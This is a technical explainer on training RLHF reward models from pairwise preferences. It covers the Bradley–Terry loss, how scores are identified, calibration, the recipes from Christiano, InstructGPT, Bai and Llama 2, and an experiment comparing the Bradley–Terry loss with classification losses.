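# Training reward models on pairwise preferences: the Bradley–Terry loss, regularisation, and calibration to acceptance probability

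## How pairwise choices become scores

A reward model is a statistical model that gives a response to a prompt a single number, its score. The responses usually come from a language model, and developers want higher scores for the responses that people prefer. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model further so that its responses earn higher scores. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

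A reward model has to learn its scores because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, though most readers recognise one when they see it. Lambert traces RLHF to problems of this kind, where people cannot spell out the goal but can give simple signals about it. For example, an annotator can read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The two responses, with a label for the preferred one, form a preference pair, and the usual reward model learns from a large collection of such pairs.

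Developers could instead ask annotators to grade each response, say from 1 to 10, but people apply such scales differently from one another and from one response to the next. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a slightly generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both of two handwriting specimens placed side by side. Grades given in that mood would both be too high, but a choice between the specimens would be much the same because the generosity raises both. Comparison can also distort judgment, since a specimen looks worse next to an unusually fine one, though Thurstone judged this effect slight for material as complex as handwriting. The larger drawback is that comparison also cancels everything else that raises or lowers both responses together, including how good the pair is as a whole.

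### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how a choice depends on the two responses. The most common reward models use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response i has a strength p_i, a positive number, and

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A response three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so practitioners write p_i = e^(r_i) and work with the score r_i. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives the second form of the model,

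P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Read backwards, the formula makes the log-odds of preferring i to j equal to the difference of their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, a difference of 2 means 88% and a difference of 3 means 95%.

Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, used the Bradley–Terry formula in a 1929 paper to rate chess players from tournament results. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the subject then saw little development for about 25 years, until Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the model. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, roughly that the odds between two options do not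 depend on which other options are available. Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

One of the derivations shows where the logistic function comes from. Suppose that a person who reads response i forms an impression u_i = r_i + ε_i, a fixed score plus noise that differs from one reading to the next, and that the person picks the response with the larger impression. Economists call this a random-utility model. Let the noise terms be independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The chance that the impression of j falls below some value x is then exp(−p_j e^(−x)), with p_j = e^(r_j) as before. Response i wins if its own impression lands at x and the impression of j falls below x, so one multiplies the density of u_i at x by that chance and adds up over all values of x:

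P(i preferred to j) = ∫ p_i e^(−x) exp(−p_i e^(−x)) exp(−p_j e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the right-hand side into the integral of p_i exp(−(p_i + p_j)t) over t from 0 to infinity, which equals p_i/(p_i + p_j).

Hamilton and colleagues take a rationale for using the Gumbel distribution from a 1967 paper. If an impression is the strongest of many small stimuli, it typically follows a Gumbel distribution, whereas if it is their average, it typically follows a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model. No one knows which describes a person reading two chatbot answers, but it matters little because the two models usually give very similar fits.

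A single choice shows which option someone prefers, but not by how much. The size of the preference comes from how often people choose the other way. Thurstone built his scale on this inconsistency, in which the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, quantified this with an existing set of 31,854 judgments, in which 25 people decided which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. One label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

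### From the model to a training loss

In Zermelo's setting, each player has a separate rating, which can only be estimated from that player's games. This would not work for language models, because nearly every response that needs a score is new. A neural network therefore computes the score as a function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y, using the same weights for all prompts. It can then apply what it learns from one pair of responses to similar ones.

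The network is usually a converted language model. A language model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each position in a text, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the usual reward model design, as Lambert describes it, developers attach a small linear layer that takes the hidden state at the last token of the response. The layer multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the products to give one number for the whole response. Training adjusts these weights together with the rest of the network.

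For one preference pair, write r_w for the score of the preferred response and r_l for the score of the other. The model gives the recorded choice the probability σ(r_w − r_l). Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise, the logistic loss:

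L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) = log(1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l))).

The loss is about 0.7 when the scores are equal, 0.1 when the preferred response leads by 2.2, and 2.3 when it trails by 2.2. It keeps falling as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so scores can grow without limit where no label contradicts the others.

The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of the loss with respect to r_w is

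−(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)),

and the derivative with respect to r_l is the same quantity with a plus sign. Each training step thus pushes the preferred response up and the other one down with equal force. The force equals the probability that the model had given to the choice the annotator did not make. If the model had put 90% on the recorded choice, the push is 0.1; if it had put 10% on it, the push is 0.9. In Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, the same quantity appears as a residual, the observed outcome minus the predicted one. The Elo system for rating chess players takes this very step after every game.

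If training adjusts only the last layer's weights v and keeps the hidden state h fixed, the score is linear, r = v·h, and the difference between the two responses' scores is r_w − r_l = v·(h_w − h_l). Minimising the loss is then logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the feature difference h_w − h_l as its input.

This regression has no intercept. A constant that the last layer adds to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An intercept added to the difference itself would favour one slot in the pair, regardless of which response occupies it. If the slots are positions on the annotator's screen, the intercept would measure a habit such as picking the response on the left, and some extensions of the model include one for that purpose (sports statisticians use it for home advantage). In the loss above, the slots are "preferred"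 and "other", so every row has the same outcome, and the model could fit all the labels by increasing the intercept without using the responses.

### Three responses and two differences

Suppose annotators compare responses to one prompt, preferring A to B in 3 of 4 comparisons and B to C in 3 of 4. The odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so the two scores in each pair differ by the logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0, which makes B's score 1.10 and A's 2.20. Although nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A would win 90% of the time, because a difference of 2.20 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, the product of the two 3-to-1 odds. Hamilton and colleagues show, following the statistician I. J. Good, that this rule of multiplying odds along a chain is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model without any reference to noise.

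The prediction can fail. Suppose annotators compare each pair twenty times. A beats B 15 times and B beats C 15 times, the same proportions as before, but A beats C only 12 times, or 60%. The log-odds of A over C are then 0.41, but the model requires 2.20. The model has only two free score differences, and no choice of them reproduces all three observed frequencies. In general, n responses have n(n − 1)/2 probabilities but only n − 1 free scores (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so ten responses have 45 probabilities and nine free scores.

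The loss still has a minimum, where its gradient is zero and each response's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. A has 27 wins, B has 20 and C has 13. B won half of its 40 comparisons, so its score lies midway between the other two. If d is the gap between neighbouring scores, A's expected wins are 20σ(d) + 20σ(2d). Setting this to 27 gives d ≈ 0.49, so the scores are 0.99, 0.49 and 0. The model predicts 62% for both A over B and B over C, but annotators chose the first response 75% of the time in each pair. It predicts 73% for A over C, but annotators chose A 60% of the time. All three predictions are off by 13 percentage points, even though every response's total of wins is exactly right. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, a misfit this large would occur about one time in thirty with twenty comparisons per pair. With two hundred comparisons per pair and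 the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Replacing σ with another curve would not help. In any model where a wider score gap means a more reliable win, A must beat C at least 75% of the time, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Statisticians call this property strong stochastic transitivity, and the 60% win rate violates it.

Xing's general condition is that scores can reproduce a set of choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 1.10 + 1.10 − 0.41 = 1.79, so no scores can reproduce the frequencies exactly. According to Xing, such a loop can arise when annotators' attention varies from pair to pair. One pair may differ by an obvious flaw and another by a subtle error that few annotators notice, so the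 second pair will look closer in quality than it is.

This can reverse the ranking of two responses as well as distort their scores. In a case that Xing constructs, A is truly the best response and C the worst, and the majority is right about every pair: roughly 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. The fitted scores reproduce these totals, so B scores higher than A even though most annotators who compared the two preferred A. This error can't be detected from the labels alone, because annotators split almost evenly both when two responses are equally good and when people miss a large difference between them.

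The evidence so far suggests that the misfit can be small in real data. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models without knowing which is which. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds lay in loops that no set of scores can reproduce. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and the excess had a p-value of 0.008. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which was noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess weakened to a p-value of 0.06. The votes also pool many prompts and many voters, and pooling can create loops by itself. So one number per model is strictly wrong for these data but loses very little predictive accuracy. The test doesn't show how large the problem is for individual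 responses, which are what a reward model scores.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even a perfect fit determines the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding c(x), any function of the prompt alone, to the score of every response leaves the loss unchanged, because the difference (r_w + c(x)) − (r_l + c(x)) is still r_w − r_l. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same observation. In a chess league this is harmless because all players share one constant, which a convention such as an average rating of zero can fix. Preference data have a separate constant for every prompt because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, not responses to different prompts.

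A score of 2 can therefore mean opposite things on two prompts. If an answer to the tax question scores 2 and its rival scores 0, the answer has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. If a limerick scores 2 and its rival scores 4, the limerick's chance is 12%. The rival limerick's score of 4 doesn't show that it is better than the tax answer either, because subtracting 10 from both limericks' scores would not change any prediction about a recorded choice. The level at which a trained network scores a prompt's responses depends on its initialisation, what it learned from other prompts and any extra terms in the loss, but not directly on the prompt's own labels. Comparing only responses to the same prompt is a habit of data collection, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement for it. A comparison between responses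 to different prompts would constrain the offset between the two prompts' scores.

Passing a single score r through σ gives the probability that the response would be preferred to one whose score is 0. Because the zero point is arbitrary, σ(r) can't be treated as the probability that the response is good. Lambert describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is "of high quality", but specifies that this means the chosen answer of a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that uses which need a trustworthy probability, such as deciding whether a response is safe to let through, require a further calibration step.

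A response's probability of being preferred is different from its acceptance probability. The first is the chance that a person picks the response over a particular alternative. The second is the chance that a person judges it good enough to use, whatever the alternatives. If two computer programs both crash, people may prefer the tidier one nine times in ten but never accept either. People may also split evenly between two programs that work and accept both every time.

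A model from educational testing makes the relation exact. Under the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, a candidate of ability r passes a test of difficulty δ with probability σ(r − δ). For the present purpose, let r be the score of a response and δ the standard it has to meet. Suppose a judge passes or fails A and B separately, and look only at the occasions when exactly one of them passes. The chance that A is the one that passes is

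e^(r_A − δ) / (e^(r_A − δ) + e^(r_B − δ)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Hamilton and colleagues give this as one of the routes to the Bradley–Terry model. The standard δ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Here are the first set of scores for A, B and C from above, under a lenient standard and a strict one:

| Response | Score | Accepted if δ = 0 | Accepted if δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 90% | 14% |
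| B | 1.10 | 75% | 5% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 2% |

Under both standards, annotators comparing pairs of responses would choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. More of these choices would not help to tell the two columns apart unless annotators could also reject every response shown.

An outcome reward model learns from single answers that a person or program has marked correct or incorrect. Developers use it mainly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. Lambert describes its architecture as very similar to that of an ordinary reward model, though it commonly makes a prediction at every token. In the simplest version, with one output s for a whole answer, the loss is −log σ(s) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an incorrect one. Adding a constant to s changes this loss, so these labels, unlike pairwise preferences, fix the level of the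 scores as well as the differences between them, and σ(s) estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

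## From simulated robots to chat assistants: the recipes of 2017 to 2023 and what remains of them

Anyone who trains a policy on scores learned from comparisons has to deal with four problems: the scores can grow without limit, they have no fixed level, annotators sometimes press the wrong key, and networks can memorise their training data. Researchers developed the usual remedies between 2017 and 2023, at first on tasks that did not involve language.

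### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to move simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the real reward or the game score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. Each choice took three to five seconds. They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each clip, or say that they couldn't tell, which excluded the pair from the data. On eight robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to those trained on the real reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

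Their reward model gives a reward to each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the summed rewards of two clips. Because both clips are the same length, adding a constant to every moment's reward doesn't change the comparison. The clips usually start from different situations, so comparing them links rewards across the whole task. This leaves essentially one free constant per task, rather than one per prompt as in preference data for language models.

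Christiano and colleagues set this constant by normalising the rewards, which means shifting them to an average of zero and rescaling them to a fixed spread. They rescaled the rewards because the reinforcement learning algorithm's settings suit rewards of a certain size. For Atari they chose a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could reuse the settings that worked with the real reward. Normalising also keeps the rewards in a steady range while the reward model is still changing. However, a difference of 1 between two normalised scores no longer corresponds to log-odds of 1.

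The next adjustment concerns mistakes. People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the right one is obvious, but under the Bradley–Terry model such a mistake becomes almost impossible as the score difference grows. At a difference of 5 it has a chance of 0.7%. One slip on such a pair produces a large loss, and training then pulls the two scores together to account for it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so for a score difference d the probability of the recorded choice becomes

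P = 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05.

No choice now has a probability below 5%, and the loss on a single label cannot exceed 3.0. If the recorded choice scores 5 below the alternative, the gradient on the scores has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss but only 0.11 under the modified loss, much as if the label were a mistake. If the gap is 2.2, the magnitudes are 0.90 and 0.58, so the model still learns from labels that contradict it less strongly.

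The assumption does not keep scores finite, and it can even make them infinite when the plain Bradley–Terry model would not. It caps predictions at 95%, so if annotators prefer one clip to another in 97 of 100 comparisons, the best fit is an infinite score difference. The plain Bradley–Terry model would give a difference of 3.5.

An L2 penalty holds the scores down by adding to the loss a term that grows with the square of the network's weights. Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, as validation data. They adjusted the penalty's coefficient during training so that the ratio of validation loss to training loss stayed in a range from 1.1 to 1.5. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising labels and needs a stronger penalty. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit even its training labels. A fixed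 coefficient would have suited these experiments badly because the labels arrived during training. In the Atari runs, the training set grew from 500 comparisons to the most recent 3,000, and a penalty strong enough for the first few hundred would probably have been too strong later.

They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. Averaging reduces errors that the models don't share, which leaves the policy less to exploit. The researchers used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show annotators, too. They started with ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. It is hard to tell from their experiments how much averaging helped, because the version without an ensemble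 also switched to random pairs.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Developers of chat assistants kept the practice of collecting fresh comparisons as the policy improves, but replaced most of the paper's other safeguards with something simpler.

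### Summaries, rankings and a single pass through the data

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to language models that summarise Reddit posts. It used the plain logistic loss, without an allowance for random answers, on a dataset that grew to 64,832 comparisons. It trained reward models from 3 to 10 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, instead of averaging an ensemble. Annotators rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only the choice. Leaving out the less confident labels made the reward model less accurate.

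To prevent overfitting, they trained for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. The network sees each comparison only once, so it can't return to a pair it already ranks correctly and widen the gap. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, that several epochs quickly overfitted their reward model and visibly worsened its validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The same team trained the language model that imitates human answers for 16 epochs. Its validation loss also began to worsen after one epoch, but people liked its answers better after more training. This kind of overfitting is less acceptable in a reward model if its score differences are to be read as probabilities, because exaggerated differences mean exaggerated confidence.

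Even a single pass can overfit if the data repeat themselves. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response could then appear in up to eight different training steps, and the reward model overfitted within one epoch. Their solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

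L = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) Σ log σ(r_w − r_l),

where the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking. The network scores each of the nine responses once, computes the 36 differences from the nine scores, and makes a single update. This saved computation and considerably improved both accuracy and loss on validation data.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. A ranking also can't contain a loop, so these labels are a poor test of whether one score per response is enough. If an annotator places A above B and B above C, the data include a win for A over C even though no one compared those two separately.

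Both teams finished by shifting the scores. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written for their own posts, to zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their annotators, explaining that the loss does not change when all rewards shift by the same amount. A single shift can't set the level for every prompt, so a positive score doesn't always mean "better than a person's answer". Suppose the reference summary scores 1.5 on one post and −1.5 on another, for an average of zero. A new summary that scores 0 has an 18% chance of beating the reference on the first post and an 82% chance on the second.

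Stiennon and colleagues themselves compared scores across posts. They reported that the reference summaries they filtered out of their dataset scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept, and translated this into being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. But the two groups summarise different posts, and their annotators compared only summaries of the same post. The figure therefore depends on the network having learned a sensible baseline score for each post, which the comparisons do not directly enforce.

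Even if the zero point were correct for every post, the score would not show whether a summary is good enough, because zero was tied to the quality of the reference summaries. To measure that quality, Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to rate summaries one at a time on a seven-point scale. Only 23% of the reference summaries received the top mark for overall quality, against 45% of the summaries from their best policy.

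### Do the predicted preferences come true?

If the scores are log-odds, a response that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for the reward models behind an assistant built at Anthropic. Their crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In most conversations they picked the more helpful response, but in others they tried to provoke the models and picked the more harmful one. The researchers typically trained the reward models, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for a single epoch. For the calibration test they held out 35% of the comparisons, an unusually large share, to get better statistics.

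They then plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response against the score difference Δ, alongside the logistic curve σ(Δ) that perfect calibration would give. Reward models trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the curve very closely. Models trained on the mixture of helpful and harmful conversations were slightly under-confident: people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than σ(Δ). So the plain logistic loss, with one pass through enough data, can produce score differences that match how often people prefer each response, without later correction.

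That result covers only pairs on which a crowdworker had a clear enough preference, because Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons where workers marked their preference as weakest. Their models would probably be over-confident on a sample that included the close calls. The probabilities also describe these particular crowdworkers, with whom Anthropic's own researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues similarly depended on who did the labelling, predicting 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on but 69.6% of other annotators' choices.

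Accuracy also fell when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly. On a separate set of test questions, the reward models made a few confident errors. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits it doesn't know, while the other response is a polished explanation with subtle errors, and the reward models scored the second much higher. The researchers had written the polished response by hand, so it differed from the model-written text in the training data. They trusted their calibration only for responses like those in training and within the range of scores they had tested, and found serious failures once a policy pushed the scores much higher.

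They were even more cautious about single scores. When testing for gender bias, they noted that the scores "are not directly meaningful" and compared the scores of sentences that differed in one gendered word.

### Llama 2 and the required margin

Bai and colleagues used the strength of a preference only to drop the weakest comparisons. Meta's researchers built it into the loss. *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of openly released language models, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators also marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or were unsure). Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each for one epoch because longer training could overfit. The loss for the helpfulness model is

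L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m),

where the margin m depends on the annotator's mark. With a margin of 3, the preferred response has to lead by 3 before the loss falls to 0.7, the value that a tie has under the plain loss. The researchers tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness data:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
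| Smaller margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Larger margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy without a margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with smaller margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with larger margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is at most 1.6 percentage points, on the clearest pairs, and averages about half a point. On the closest pairs, the larger margins did slightly worse than no margin. Without error bars, it is hard to know whether differences of a few tenths of a point are meaningful.

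The margin has a bigger effect on what the score differences mean. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons and always mark the winner as slightly better. The score difference d settles where the pushes from the two kinds of label balance:

0.75 σ(m − d) = 0.25 σ(m + d).

With no margin, d is 1.10 and σ(d) equals the true 75%. With the smaller margin of 1/3, d rises to 1.29 and σ(d) to 78%. With the larger margin of 1, d is 1.78 and σ(d) is 86%. The ranking of A and B doesn't change, but anyone who reads d as log-odds would be over-confident. The agreement that Bai and colleagues found for the plain loss therefore doesn't hold for a model trained with margins.

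Meta's researchers also found that adding a margin split the test-set scores into two groups at the extremes, and that larger margins strengthened this effect. They suggested further work on calibration, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. Before training the policy, they also whitened the scores, giving them a mean of zero and a standard spread, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for robots.

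For safety, Meta's annotators recorded whether each response was safe as well as which one they preferred. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons and both were safe in 47%. In the other 18%, only the preferred response was safe. A reward model trained only on the preferences cannot distinguish the unsafe winners in that 35% from the safe winners in the rest, except by generalising from other pairs.

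The researchers therefore added a second term to the safety model's loss, which trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They passed the score through σ and counted a response as flagged if the result was below 0.5. The model flagged 73.0% of the unsafe responses without the extra term and 90.4% with it. Part of this gain could come from a shift of the zero point, which would also flag more safe responses, and the comparison does not include a false-alarm rate. But the extra term also raised the accuracy on pairs, which a constant shift would not change, from 63.7% to 64.5%. During reinforcement learning the researchers set a stricter threshold of 0.15. At that threshold, 89% of the flagged responses in the test set were unsafe, but the filter caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. When a response scored below the threshold, the policy received its safety score as the reward instead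 of its helpfulness score.

*Llama 2* also directly tests scores for single responses. Three annotators rated each response on a seven-point scale, and the researchers plotted the reward model's average score against the rating. They judged the two well calibrated and concluded that the score can measure a single response, despite the pairwise training. For helpfulness, this is evidence that a network can learn scores that are comparable across prompts, even though the loss does not require it. The evidence is weaker for safety, because the safety model was also trained on the extra labels. "Calibrated" also has a looser meaning here than in the work of Bai and colleagues, because an average score that rises with the ratings does not give the probability that a response with a particular score is good enough.

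### More and cleaner pairs

Much of the effort in later work has gone into the comparisons themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. In the curation, people first supply careful judgments, and language models under human guidance then judge many more pairs than people could. The curated part is about 400 times the size of the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released.

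Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering their labels generally hurt accuracy, whereas the Skywork developers report that their curated data outperform all existing collections of preference pairs. The two findings need not conflict. Stiennon's team had trained and supervised its annotators closely, and it had only about 65,000 comparisons, so it could not discard many. A developer who starts with 40 million pairs can discard or correct many and still have a large dataset.

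At its release in July 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks the developers used, and the 1.7-billion model beat the best earlier 70-billion model on average. The benchmarks cover general preferences, factual correctness, safety, resistance to style bias, and picking the best of many responses. To the extent that these tests check which response scores highest, they can't detect an arbitrary zero point or a stretched scale, because neither changes the order of the responses.

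## An experiment with 12,000 runs: Bradley–Terry against ordinary classification

The Bradley–Terry model suits contestants who meet many times. By 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, by contrast, annotators usually compare a response with only one other, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. The number needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least in proportion to N log N. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) asked why the Bradley–Terry model should work on such sparse data, and whether developers need it at all.

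A reward model scores all responses with the same function, which connects the pairs in the data. If each response had a separately fitted score, the pairs would be unconnected. Sports analysts similarly rate a new team by its line-up and budget, and Springall added features of the compared items to the Bradley–Terry model in 1973. For a response, the features are its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text.

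### What the convergence proof promises

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss eventually learns the true preference probabilities. The proof assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and that near-certain comparisons are rare. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the error after n comparisons shrinks like n^(−k), with

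k = (1 + a)m / ((1 + a)m + d),

where d is the length of the embedding, m measures how smooth the true score is, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how rare the near-certain comparisons are.

The exponent k depends mostly on d, the length of the embedding. With a = 1 and m = 2, k is 4/(4 + d). If the embedding had 20 entries, halving the bound would take 64 times as many comparisons. With 1,000 entries, not unusual for a language model, it would take 2^251 times as many, a number with 76 digits. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit of infinite data, but it doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. Presumably the score is a much simpler function of real embeddings than the worst case the proof covers.

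Score differences are estimated most accurately from comparisons between responses of similar quality, because an error in a probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the log-odds. An error of one percentage point shifts the score difference by 0.04 when p is 50%, but by 0.5 when p is 98%.

### Order consistency

The second part of the argument is that most of this precision may be unnecessary. If developers only want the best of several responses, the learned score r̂ just has to put responses in the same order as the true score r. For any two responses, to the same prompt or to different ones,

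(r̂_1 − r̂_2)(r_1 − r_2) > 0.

Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. It holds exactly when r̂ is an increasing function of r, however stretched or bent. Under best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, every such function picks the same response. (Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the rewards, so the argument doesn't carry over to it directly.)

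Nobody observes the true order, only labels that are sometimes wrong. The researchers prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels must also agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak. If a model matches 99.75% of the labels and the annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the proof guarantees the correct order for 75% of pairs. In the main experiments, about three labels in ten are wrong, so no model could match the labels nearly that well, and the support for order consistency there comes from the experimental results.

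### The two losses

Once only the order matters, other losses become possible. The alternative that Sun and colleagues propose breaks up the pairs. It labels each response as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's logit, the log-odds it gives to "winner", serves as the score. With r for a Bradley–Terry score and s for a logit, the losses on one preference pair are

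Bradley–Terry: L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Classification: L = −log σ(s_w) − log(1 − σ(s_l)).

The second is the loss used to train an outcome reward model, with the label "won" in place of "correct". Because it needs no pairs, developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees. But the prediction is no longer guaranteed to reverse when the two responses swap places, since a classifier can predict that both will win. More importantly, this method discards the information about which response each one was compared with.

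Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that annotators compare only neighbours, choosing the better one 73% of the time. If they compare A with B and C with D twice as often as they compare B with C, then B wins 42% of its comparisons and C wins 58%. The classifier ranks C above B because B had the harder opponents. The Bradley–Terry loss takes the opponents into account and, given enough data, recovers all four scores up to a constant.

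The classifier gets the order right if all responses face the same mix of opponents, because a response with a higher score then has a better chance against each of them. But its logits are not Bradley–Terry scores. In a large pool where a third of the responses score 2, a third 0 and a third −2, a response that scores 2 beats a random opponent 79% of the time, and one that scores 0 does so 50% of the time. Their logits are 1.31 and 0. Treating the difference as the log-odds that the first beats the second gives a probability of 79%, but the true probability is 88%.

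As with an outcome reward model, the loss also fixes the level of the scores, and here σ(s) estimates the chance that a response beats a random opponent. This is not an acceptance probability, because if both responses in each pair come from the same language model, half of the responses to every prompt are winners, even if all of them are unusable.

### The experiment

The researchers compared the two losses on six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4. The prompts came from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Each model wrote ten responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

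The researchers simulated all the labelling. They treated the scores of an existing open reward model, which they call the golden reward model, as the true scores. A simulated annotator chose the response with the higher golden score with probability σ(β|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the two golden scores, so a larger β means a more reliable annotator. Six values of β from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. The researchers also varied the number of labelled pairs (5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000) and the way of choosing them, and repeated each run with five random seeds. All reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B. Each run took less than half an hour on one processor core, which made more than 12,000 runs feasible.

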